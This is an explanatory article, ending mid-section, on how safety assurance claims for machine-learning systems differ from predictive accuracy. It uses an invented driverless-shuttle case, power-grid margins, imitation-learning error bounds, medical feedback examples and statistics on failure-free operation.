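# Safety assurance for AI systems and how it differs from predictive accuracy

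## What a safety assurance claim says

Safety assurance is the process of justifying confidence that a system is acceptably safe, meaning that it will cause certain harms very rarely or never, under stated conditions and for as long as people use it. Engineers developed the practice for systems whose failures can kill, such as railways, aircraft and nuclear plants, and now also apply it to systems that contain machine-learning models, which learn their behaviour from training examples. Developers of these models usually report predictive accuracy, the share of test cases the model got right. A model with high accuracy can still be unsafe, because its few errors may occur in the cases where errors cause harm.

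Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that even successful work to make AI more reliable does not amount to assurance until someone can justify a claim that failures will stay below some bound. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) uses the ISO definition of a claim, which is a true-or-false statement that limits both the value of a clearly defined property and the uncertainty about whether the value falls within that limit.

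### A claim about a shuttle

Take an invented case. A town runs driverless shuttles on a fixed route, and a camera-based pedestrian detector passes the positions of people to the software that plans the braking. In full, an assurance claim might read:

> Shuttles of model A with software release 3.1 will kill a pedestrian through a missed or late detection no more than once in 10⁸ hours of operation. This bound applies to driving the town route at up to 30 km/h, by day or under street lighting, in dry weather or rain but not in fog or snow. It holds for two years, or until someone alters the vehicle or the route. Given the evidence, the probability that the bound is correct is at least 95%.

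The claim covers the whole shuttle because the detector alone doesn't determine whether a pedestrian gets hurt. If it misses someone, the outcome also depends on the planning software, the brakes and any backup for the detector. The backup might be a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether inputs, outputs or assumptions remain acceptable, together with a fallback, a simpler or safer behaviour that the shuttle switches to when the monitor raises an alarm.

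*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how engineers work down from the system, asking how each learned component could contribute to a hazard and deriving that component's requirements from the answer. In an example from *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), a pedestrian recognition function must correctly detect each pedestrian within the critical range in any sequence of N images, well enough to avoid a collision. Missing a pedestrian in one image need not violate that requirement. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for the detector in an emergency braking system, instead requires a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres. On the internal test data, the detector missed 173 of 61,845 cases, or 0.28%. The 7% limit can't be compared directly with a limit of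 one death in 10⁸ hours, because the first covers wrong outputs and the second covers deaths. Converting between them requires knowing how many consecutive misses it takes to hit a person and how often a person is in the vehicle's path.

The shuttle's figure of 10⁸ hours is based on the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles on predefined areas or routes. A footnote in these rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative limit. Shuttles can kill in other ways than by missing pedestrians, so the invented claim allots a tenth of the limit to missed pedestrians, or one death per 10⁸ hours. At that rate, twenty shuttles running twelve hours a day for two years, about 175,000 hours in total, would have about a 1 in 570 chance of causing even one such death.

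### Failures and hazards

A failure occurs when a system departs from the behaviour its users or designers require. A failure is caused by a fault, such as a design mistake, which produces an error, meaning a wrong value somewhere inside the system. A well-built system may catch the error before it leads to a failure. Only some failures are dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby give a failed train that comes to a halt as an example of a safe one.

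The detector can miss a person or report one who is not there. A false alarm, such as braking for a shadow, is mostly a nuisance, although a hard stop can throw a standing passenger. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show why an assessor should count the two kinds of failure separately in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. If an operating log records that a classifier failed but not how, even a cautious reading of the log can lead to a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

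A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm. Here, the hazard is the shuttle approaching a person the detector has not registered. If the detector misses someone who stays on the far pavement, it has failed, but nobody is in danger. Hazards can also arise while every component works to its specification. Bloomfield and Rushby trace many of the worst recent accidents to unanticipated interactions among components.

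Legal usage can be narrower, which matters when reading official records of "failures". The European Commission's regulation defines a failure as the end of an intended behaviour "due to a fault manifestation". A detector that misses a pedestrian in low sun, with nothing broken, has therefore not failed in the legal sense. The regulation covers such misses under "operational safety". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended several neighbouring definitions but did not change the definition of failure.

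### The conditions, and how often each occurs

The operating envelope is the set of conditions in which the designers intend a system to work and for which they claim safety. In road transport it is called the operational design domain (ODD), and it can include limits on weather, place, time of day and traffic. Hodge and colleagues point out that once a system leaves its ODD, nobody can assume that the safety guarantees still hold. Assessors may also divide the envelope into smaller parts. Salako and Muhammad give the example of an "operational slice" that covers daytime urban driving on a dry road, at a junction with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with a single software version.

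A list of permitted conditions leaves out how often each one comes up. That is the operational profile, and the failure rate depends on it directly. If *p(i)* is the probability of meeting situation *i* inside the envelope, and *f(i)* is 1 when the system's output in that situation breaks the requirement and 0 when it does not, then

$$\text{probability of failure} = \sum_i p(i)\,f(i).$$

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* calls a system acceptably safe when this weighted sum is small enough to meet the acceptance criterion. The sum can change substantially with the weights, as an invented example shows. Suppose 95% of the shuttle's encounters with pedestrians happen in good visibility, where the detector misses one person in 100,000, and 5% happen on rainy nights, where it misses one in 1,000. Overall, it misses about 6 in 100,000. If the share of encounters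 on rainy nights doubles in a wet winter, the overall rate rises to about 11 in 100,000, even though the detector and the operating envelope are the same. A test set with only 1% of encounters on rainy nights would have given a rate of about 2 in 100,000.

Errors of that last kind are hard to rule out because nobody knows exactly which situations occur on an open street or how often. Any measured failure rate is therefore an approximation that rests on assumptions about both.

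### Chance in the world and ignorance about the system

Two kinds of uncertainty run through the claim. Some of it is variability in the world: who walks down the street on a given evening, how the light falls, whether someone steps out. An assessor who knew the shuttle's failure rate perfectly would still be unable to predict whether Tuesday's run will go well. The rest is ignorance about the system. The failure rate has some value, and the assessor does not know it. More testing reduces the ignorance and leaves the variability where it was. (The technical names are aleatory uncertainty for the variability and epistemic uncertainty for the ignorance.)

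For this reason the claim contains two probabilities, which are easy to confuse. The bound of 10⁻⁸ per hour describes the shuttle on its street, while the 95% confidence describes how strongly the evidence supports that bound. If the shuttle drives another thousand hours without incident, it is as dangerous as before, but the assessor is entitled to more confidence in the bound. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) distinguishes the two in its notation by attaching a confidence level, 0.9999 in one example, to each inequality about the probability of a safety-related failure in a stated scope of use. Either number is nearly useless without the other, since weak evidence can support a lax bound with high confidence or a strict bound with very little.

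Confidence can be classical or Bayesian. A classical confidence level of 95% means that, over many repetitions of the same test, the method used would produce bounds that hold at least 95% of the time. A Bayesian probability of 95% is a degree of belief that this claim is true, given the evidence and what the assessor had reason to believe beforehand. The shuttle's claim uses the Bayesian kind, as do Salako and Muhammad. Their conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) starts from the least favourable prior belief consistent with what an assessor can defend, then updates it on operating evidence.

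Some uncertainty can't be expressed as any such number. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* borrows a four-level scale from the economist Sheila Dow. The first level is randomness in the world, and the second is measurable degrees of belief. The third is doubt about whether the evidence is complete, and the fourth is doubt about whether anyone understands the process that generates the outcomes. For the shuttle, a narrow confidence interval around the miss rate would resolve uncertainty at the second level. It would not help if the test images contained no wheelchair users, or if nobody could show that the images were a fair sample of the street.

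A bound and a confidence figure therefore need a supporting argument, and engineers call the document that contains it a safety case. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, gives the standard definition. A safety case sets out an organized argument, together with the evidence behind it, to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Safety cases are now coming into use for road vehicles worldwide. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft required a safety case from manufacturers, among other things, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

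### When the world moves away from the data

The shuttle's safety claim covers two years, but the evidence for it comes from before that period begins. A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build and test a model and the data the model receives in use. Hodge and colleagues classify shifts by what changes and what stays the same. In the shuttle example, the input *x* is a camera image, and the correct answer *y* is whether a pedestrian is present.

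In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes, while the relation between an image and its right answer, *p(y|x)*, stays the same. Suppose the developers collected most of their images in summer, and in December the shuttle drives in low sun and early dusk. The right answer for an image of a person is the same at dusk, but the detector was trained on few such images. Faults can cause the same kind of shift, as when a camera mounting works loose and the images blur.

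In a concept shift, the correct answer changes while the images stay the same. If the town orders its shuttles to give electric scooter riders the same protection as people on foot, images of scooter riders that the detector used to classify correctly as "no pedestrian" become misses, and nothing in the camera feed would show that the rule had changed.

A label shift changes how often each outcome occurs, *p(y)*, but not how the inputs for each outcome are distributed, *p(x|y)*. For example, if a new tram stop opens on the route, three times as many people might cross the road while pedestrians as a group look the same as before. Even if the detector misses the same fraction of them, it now misses three times as many per hour, and the safety claim is stated per hour. Hodge and colleagues also use the term when an entirely new class appears. Real changes seldom involve only one kind of shift.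 A new primary school, for example, would bring more pedestrians and also shorter ones.

An out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those in the training data, may be inside or outside the operating envelope. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its operational design domain, while a rare European sign that appeared in only a few training images is inside it, but the model may never have learned to recognize it. For the shuttle, a person in carnival costume at noon in July would be well inside the envelope and possibly unlike anything in the training set.

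### How rare is rare enough

Airliners have the strictest familiar target. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. Such a failure must be so improbable that nobody expects it during the whole operational life of all aircraft of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that a modern type makes 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights in total, of about 90 minutes each, so the failure rate can be no higher than about 10⁻⁹ per hour. One aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to accumulate 10⁹ hours.

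The FAA relaxes the figure for conditions with milder consequences. Hazardous conditions, which may kill or seriously injure a few people, must occur no more than about 10⁻⁷ times per flight hour. The limit is about 10⁻⁵ for major conditions, which may cause some injuries, and about 10⁻³ for minor ones. Meeting the limit is usually not enough. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, and it treats a calculated probability as some evidence of compliance, "but not necessarily sufficient".

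The target for cars is less settled. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the United States has a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, and they consider a limit of one death per billion miles for self-driving cars. At an average of 30 mph, that is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which they round to about 10⁻⁷. They doubt that this would satisfy the public. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, observed that Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year and that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. A target 100 or 1,000 times better than human drivers would require cars to be as safe as airliners or safer.

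Bloomfield and Rushby roughly label assurance as weak for failure rates around 10⁻³, modest for 10⁻⁶, strong for 10⁻⁹ and exceptional for 10⁻¹², a level they think existential risks from artificial general intelligence might require. If these are rates per hour of continuous running, 10⁻³ means a failure about every six weeks and 10⁻⁶ means one about every 114 years. The shuttle's 10⁻⁸ lies between modest and strong. Bloomfield and Rushby call all these allocations speculative because the right value depends on how many systems are in use, how people use them and what harm they can do.

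### A forecast beside an assurance claim

The same detector can also give the probability that an image contains a pedestrian. Its developers can check its calibration, which is how closely these probabilities match observed frequencies, so about nine in ten of the images it gives a 90% probability should contain a pedestrian. Calibration and accuracy describe averages over many cases, but some safety requirements apply to each case. For example, the European Commission's regulation requires a driverless vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at no more than 5 km/h. Hitting one such pedestrian breaches the requirement, even if the vehicle has a good record with others.

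The argument behind an assurance claim also has to remain valid while the system runs, whereas a forecast score describes a past test and stays true of that test whatever happens later. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Kelly (2026) therefore treats confidence in such an argument as something to revise during operation.

| | Forecast | Assurance claim |
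|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Average error or calibration over test cases | Upper bound on the rate of a stated harm, with a confidence attached |
| Population | Cases like those in the test data | Everything the system meets inside its operating envelope, weighted by the operational profile |
| Rare cases | Count in proportion to their number, so they barely move the score | Can decide the outcome, because they may carry most of the harm |
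| Validity over time | Describes performance on the date of the test | Covers a stated period, and needs fresh support when the system or its surroundings change |
| Limits that must hold | None beyond the average | Some apply in every case, such as sparing the unobstructed pedestrian |

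## Why an accurate predictor can be unsafe

At least four separate mechanisms can make an accurate predictor unsafe. Each depends on assumptions, so an assessor can set one aside by showing that its assumptions don't hold for the system.

### Averages hide rare harm

Suppose the town tests two pedestrian detectors for its shuttles on the same 10,800 images, of which 900 contain a person. Detector A assigns a 90% probability of containing a person to 1,000 images, and 900 of them do. It assigns 0% to the other 9,800, and none of them does. Detector B assigns 100% to 800 images, all of which contain a person, and 1% to the remaining 10,000, of which 100 contain a person.

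Both detectors are perfectly calibrated. If the shuttle treats any probability above 50% as a person, each detector makes 100 errors, for an accuracy of 99.07%. But A's errors are all false alarms, while B's are all missed people, one in nine of those present. Their Brier scores are also close, at 0.0083 for A and 0.0092 for B. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Changing the threshold wouldn't make B safe to use, because the shuttle would have to brake at a probability of 1% to catch the 100 people B misses, and it would then brake for every image.

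The example assumes that a miss does more harm than a false alarm and that the score counts them equally. Developers often also report recall, the share of people found, which would reveal the problem with B. But recall counts all missed people equally. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a street scene in which a detector reported five objects, all correctly, and missed four others. Precision, the share of reports that are correct, was 100%, and recall was 56%. One of the missed objects was a cyclist, and because a collision would probably have been fatal, the scene scored 0 on the proposed safety metric. Recall would still have been 56% if the detector had found the cyclist and missed a parked van.

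The benchmarks that developers use to choose between detectors can have this problem too. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) compares four detector designs, with 11 trained copies of each. The test images held 348 clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 metres, the distance an automatic emergency brake needs at 30 km/h, and 1,269 further away. The standard benchmark score therefore mostly reflected performance on the distant ones. One design led on every score, but the designs that came second and last on the benchmark swapped places when the researchers scored only nearby pedestrians and counted only false alarms unrelated to any real person.

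Even the score for nearby pedestrians is an average over nine alarm thresholds. At the most sensitive setting, seven of the 44 detectors still missed one each of the 348 nearby pedestrians. None of the seven used the design with the worst average.

### A limit that must hold every time

Grid operators set the output of power stations with a calculation called optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest plan that keeps every line within its limit. Suppose a cheap power station feeds a city through a line with a limit of 100 MW. The cheapest plan uses the line fully, so the planned flow is exactly 100 MW. The actual flow is 100 + *ε*, where *ε* is the forecast error. If the error is symmetric around zero with a standard deviation of 1 MW, then

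$$P(\text{flow} > 100) = P(\varepsilon > 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A forecast with a typical error of 1% leads to loads above the limit half the time. Making the forecast ten times more accurate would make the overloads smaller but just as frequent.

The operator can plan for a flow of 100 − *m* instead, leaving a margin *m*. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the probability of an overload is 1 − Φ(*m*/*σ*), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With *σ* = 1 MW, a margin of 3.09 MW reduces overloads to 1 in 1,000, and 4.75 MW reduces them to 1 in a million.

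*Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (Bienstock, Chertkov and Harnett, 2012) builds margins of this kind into the planning calculation and simulates what happens without them. On a model of the Polish grid under heavy load, with wind supplying only 2% of the power, the standard calculation left six lines over their limits more than 45% of the time. A line heats up gradually and may take minutes to trip, so an overload of a few seconds may not matter. The paper therefore uses the probability of an overload as a proxy for the share of time a line spends too hot.

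The margins depend heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution. *Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints* (Roald, Oldewurtel and colleagues, 2015) gives a margin that suffices for every symmetric, single-peaked distribution with a known standard deviation *σ*. For small overload probabilities *p*, this margin is *σ*√(2/(9*p*)).

| Permitted overloads | Margin if errors are normal | Margin for any symmetric, single-peaked errors |
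|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 MW | 14.9 MW |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 MW | 471 MW |

The last figure is nearly five times the capacity of the line, so an operator who knows only the standard deviation and general shape of the errors can't guarantee a rate as low as one overload in a million, however much capacity they hold back. These are worst cases, and real errors are usually less extreme. Roald and colleagues found that flows can be close to normal when many independent sources contribute to them. They also cite evidence that minute-to-minute changes in European wind power follow Student's *t*-distribution, which has heavier tails. With four degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation of 1 MW, errors following that distribution would exceed the 4.75 MW margin about 1.3 times in 1,000, or 1,300 times as often as planned.

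An ordinary check can miss the difference between an accurate predictor and a safe one. *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves* (Costilla-Enriquez, Ortega-Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic data modelled on New York to calculate how much spare generating capacity a grid needs to absorb forecast errors. Reserves that assumed normally distributed errors met the target of covering 90% of deviations, and often exceeded it, but the assumption underestimated the risk from the remaining deviations in most zones. *Joint Stochastic Model for Electric Load, Solar and Wind Power* (Carmona and Yang, 2022) examines 11 February 2018, when demand in one region ran far above the forecast. The simulations mostly covered that day's demand when the model had heavy tails. Without heavy tails, an operator would have assigned the actual demand a likelihood of zero.

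Forecast errors that are harmless on a power line with plenty of spare capacity can overload a line running near its limit, and optimization pushes plans towards the limits. Engineers can prove that some trained networks never propose a plan beyond a grid's limits, but the resulting flow still depends on the forecast error.

### Errors that feed back

In an ordinary test, a model's outputs don't affect the next test case. But when a model steers a vehicle, each output helps determine the next input, since a slight left turn changes what the camera sees. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) found that when models learn to copy an expert's actions from recordings, errors compound, and the bound on the resulting loss in performance grows with the square of the task's length.

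The bound takes a few lines to derive. Let the task have *T* steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Let *e(t)* be the probability that the model departs from the expert's action at step *t*, in the situations the expert would have reached, and let *e* be the average of *e(t)* over all steps. A test on held-out recordings measures exactly this *e*. Until its first mistake, the model is where the expert would have been, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step *t* is at most *e(t)*. After the mistake, the model may face situations that never occur in the recordings. The test gives no information about its behaviour there, so the bound has to allow a cost of 1 for each of the *T* − *t* + 1 steps from the mistake onwards. Adding up,

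$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e(t)\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e(t) \;=\; eT^2.$$

If the errors are spread evenly over the task, the first sum comes to about half of *eT*².

Suppose a model makes ten steering decisions a second for one minute, so *T* = 600, and errs on average once in 10,000 decisions, so *e* = 0.0001. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected number of bad steps would be *eT*, or 0.06. The bound, *eT*², allows an average of up to 36 bad steps, or 3.6 seconds of bad driving in that minute. Over two minutes, *eT* doubles to 0.12 steps, while the bound quadruples to 144.

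This is a worst case in which the model never recovers from a mistake. A model that drifts slightly and then corrects itself has a total error much closer to *eT*. Several methods try to train models to recover in this way. Ross and Bagnell got stronger guarantees by training over several rounds and gradually passing control from the expert to the model. A later method, DAgger, lets the model act and has the expert say what to do in the situations the model reaches. Both need an expert on call during training, which can be expensive or, in a fast vehicle, dangerous.

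Sometimes recordings alone are enough. When the actions are discrete, as in choosing the next word of a text, changing the training loss may remove the harmful dependence on length, according to work by Foster and colleagues described in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). Steering angles, however, are continuous, and a model almost never reproduces the expert's angle exactly. In the sense used above, *e* is therefore close to 1, and the bound is not useful.

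For continuous actions, the worst case is worse than quadratic. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic imitator trained only on recordings can make errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in control tasks where disturbances die out quickly by themselves. The proof uses pairs of systems that the recordings are too sparse to tell apart, where the right correction for one destabilizes the other. In a simulation of one such system, sending no control signal eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned controllers.

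Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways to avoid this problem. One is action chunking, which means committing to a sequence of several actions at a time. Another is to use diffusion policies, which draw actions from a learned distribution whose shape can vary with the situation. Ordinary imitation also works if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations. An assessor relying on any of these would need evidence that it works for the vehicle being assessed, which a low error rate on held-out recordings doesn't provide.

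### Predictions that change the outcome

Some predictions lead people to act in ways that change the predicted outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that in medicine this can harm patients while the model appears to perform well.

In one example, a hospital has been giving palliative radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. Because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, the hospital now withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

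In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. Those with slow tumours have a 70% chance of surviving six months with or without treatment. Those with fast tumours have a 50% chance with treatment and 30% without. Under the old policy, which treats fast tumours, 120 patients survive. Under the new one, which doesn't, 100 do. Medical researchers often measure discrimination, the ability to rank patients correctly, by the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor has a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 under the new policy because the 20 additional deaths are among patients the model gave worse odds.

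Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that using a predictive model can harm patients without lowering the model's AUC when a hospital that had treated everyone or no one begins to treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold. The proof covers a single yes-or-no feature and assumes that the mix of patients stays the same. If the predicted outcome is good, such as survival, and treatment helps every group at least a little, the AUC cannot fall. In simulations without extreme treatment effects, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

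A rise in AUC doesn't always mean harm. If the hospital had previously treated nobody, a rise would have meant that the patients with good prospects were doing even better. AUC can also fall when a model helps patients. If doctors give preventive drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work, fewer of those patients have heart attacks and the model's ranking gets worse. A hospital that monitored only AUC might then withdraw the model.

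Calibration has a similar problem. A calibration check would flag the model in the invented example, since it predicts 50% survival for patients who now survive 30% of the time. But a treatment that worked would also make the model miscalibrated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated both before and after deployment has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment has no effect, so it is useless for deciding whom to treat.

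Because the data are all simulated, these results show that the harm is possible but not how often it occurs. Doctors do use prognostic scores in this way for small cell lung cancer, to avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how the same harm could occur with ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. If a hospital denies ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, stem-cell transplant recipients might lose access to it and die more often as a result. Later improvements in ECMO might change their prospects, but the hospital would not find out because it would no longer be treating these patients with it.

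### What better scoring repairs

For the two detectors, the problem is largely that developers used the wrong score. If the penalty is 1,000 points for a missed person and one point for a false alarm, A's total penalty is 100 points and B's is 100,000. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) proposes a similar score, a version of recall that weights each object by how critical it is. But someone still has to choose the weights, and the test data have to include the dangerous cases. A situation that arises once in a million images has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test set of 10,800 images.

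Checking calibration within subgroups also helps. Suppose all 100 people that B missed appeared in a group of 500 images taken on rainy nights. B gives those images a 1% probability of containing a person, but 20% of them do. A separate check on rainy nights would reveal the gap. The check works only for groups that somebody has thought of and that contain enough data. Twenty yes-or-no attributes, such as rain or darkness, define more than a million combinations.

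A more ambitious repair is decision-focused training, which trains a model on the quality of the decisions that follow from its predictions. Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, illustrate the idea with three routes that take 10, 12 and 30 minutes. A model that predicts 10, 12 and 20 minutes is badly wrong about the third route but still picks the fastest. A model that predicts 12, 11 and 30 has a twentieth of the squared error and picks a route that takes two minutes longer. Those two minutes are the regret, the extra cost of acting on predicted values instead of true ones. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) writes it as

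$$\ell(\hat c, c) = c^{\top}w^{*}(\hat c) - c^{\top}w^{*}(c),$$

where *c* holds the true costs, *ĉ* the predicted costs, and *w\**(·) is the best decision for a given set of costs. The gain over ordinary training varies. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) notes that when total cost is linear in the unknown quantities, reducing squared error can reduce expected regret as well.

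Most decision-focused methods minimize average regret, which can hide rare but large losses. Suppose one route always takes 30 minutes, while another takes 20 minutes nine times in ten and 60 minutes otherwise. The second has the lower average regret, 3 minutes against 9, but an ambulance service might still prefer the first. Mandi and colleagues therefore train models to minimize average regret over the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. In experiments where some options carry much heavier tail risks than others, this substantially reduces regret in those cases, but the worst 10% are still far more common than one death in 10⁸ hours.

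Their method also assumes that only the costs are uncertain and the limits are known. When a model has to predict the limits too, its errors can produce plans that break them. *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints* (2025) addresses this with one penalty for breaking limits and another for excessive caution, which the user balances. On the 100 MW line, a similar penalty for overloads would train a model to overstate the flow, in effect learning a margin. The penalty would discourage overloads without ruling them out, so someone would still have to show that they stay below one in a million.

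Rescoring old data can do little to detect harm from feedback. The formula for regret assumes that the true costs *c* are the same whatever the decision, but in the radiotherapy example the decision changes who survives. The hospital's records contain only treated patients, so no score computed from them could have revealed the twenty extra deaths. To predict those deaths, the hospital would need evidence about how radiotherapy affects each kind of tumour, or a trial that gave the model to only some clinicians. The recordings used to train a steering model are limited in the same way, because they contain only the situations a good driver got into.

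## Statistical confidence from operation without failure

The most direct evidence about a system's failure rate is a record of it running in the conditions where people will use it. Such a record includes the effects of a vehicle's decisions on what it encounters next, which a test on stored data misses. But a system that is nearly safe enough will usually have no deaths on its record. Dividing deaths by miles then gives a rate of zero, which is almost certainly too low, so an assessor needs another way to work out how strong a safety claim a clean record supports.

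### How many clean miles support a bound

Suppose a vehicle has the same small probability *p* of causing a death on every mile, and what happens on one mile doesn't affect any other. The probability of driving *n* miles without a death is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% classical confidence that the rate is below *p*, a tester needs a run so long that a vehicle with a rate of exactly *p* would complete it only 5% of the time:

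$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The 3 comes from ln 0.05, which is −2.996. For 99% confidence, the figure is about 4.6/*p*.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this calculation to driverless cars. In 2013, US road traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles by 2020 and has driven many more since. For the invented town shuttles, with a limit of one death in 10⁸ hours, the rule requires 3 × 10⁸ hours without a death, or about 3,400 years for twenty shuttles running twelve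 hours a day.

More frequent events take far fewer miles to assess. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the rule requires 3.9 million miles, which the same hundred cars would cover in two months.

These figures are all minimums because they assume no failures. A single death during the test raises the multiplier from 3 to 4.74 and the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating a fatality rate near the human one to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires 11 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars about 500 years.

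Even these calculations treat the human rate as fixed and known, though it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The rate also includes motorcycle deaths, which occur about 20 times as often per mile as road deaths overall. Excluding them would lower the human rate and so raise the number of miles needed.

### Ultra-high reliability

Strigini (2021) called the RAND result "not news". Two 1993 papers, one by Butler and Finelli and one by Littlewood and Strigini, had already made the same argument about software in aircraft and other critical systems. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) explains that the field calls a requirement "ultra-high" when it is so strict that a system could fall short of it and still pass any feasible test.

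The argument was that nobody could convincingly show complex software to be free of faults, so assessors had to allow for some. Testing would then take about 3 × 10⁹ hours without failure to show that the remaining faults caused catastrophes less than once in 10⁹ hours. With 1,000 copies running continuously, that is more than 300 years.

Bloomfield and Rushby express the difficulty as a forecast. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance of another *n* clean hours is only about 50%. One way to derive this is to treat every failure rate *λ* as equally plausible at the start. At rate *λ*, the chance of *n* clean hours is e^(−*λn*). Averaging over all rates, the chance of *m* further clean hours after the first *n* is

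$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda(n+m)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda n}\,d\lambda} = \frac{n}{n+m}.$$

After *n* hours without failure, the chance of another *m* hours without failure is one half when *m* = *n* and one in eleven when *m* = 10*n*. These values depend on the prior the assessor uses to represent ignorance. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives their square roots, which raises the chance of another *n* hours without failure to 71%.

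Neither choice would justify putting an airliner into service. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) puts the lifetime use of an aircraft type at up to 10⁸ or 10⁹ flights, while flight tests before certification might provide only 1,000. By the formula above, 1,000 flights without failure give a chance of about 1 in 100,000 that the next 10⁸ will also be free of failure. Airliners do far better, so justified confidence in them must come mostly from knowing how engineers designed and checked them. The statistical problem is how to combine that knowledge with the record of flights without failure, without overstating either.

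### Adding what the assessor already knows

Doubt about earlier safety work can outweigh the number that the work produced. In an example from Strigini (2025), a safety analysis concludes that a system has a 10⁻⁷ probability of a mishap per mission. The assessor is 90% sure that the analysis is right and thinks that the probability could be 10⁻² if it is wrong. The overall probability is then

$$0.9\times10^{-7} + 0.1\times10^{-2} \approx 10^{-3},$$

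which is 10,000 times the original figure and comes almost entirely from the 10% doubt. If the assessor could defend a backup claim of 10⁻⁴ that holds even when the main analysis is wrong, the overall figure would fall to about 10⁻⁵. Clean missions help too, because they make the bad case less and less plausible.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, which assessors can rarely justify. The choice of prior would hardly matter if there were many failures to count, but it can determine the result when there are none. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires much less prior information. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studied a simple case with a single expert claim that might be wrong. *Assessing Safety-Critical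 Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended CBI to driverless cars and to records that include some failures.

Their assessor begins with two statements about the unknown probability *X* of a death per mile:

$$\Pr(X \le \varepsilon) = \theta, \qquad \Pr(X \ge p_l) = 1.$$

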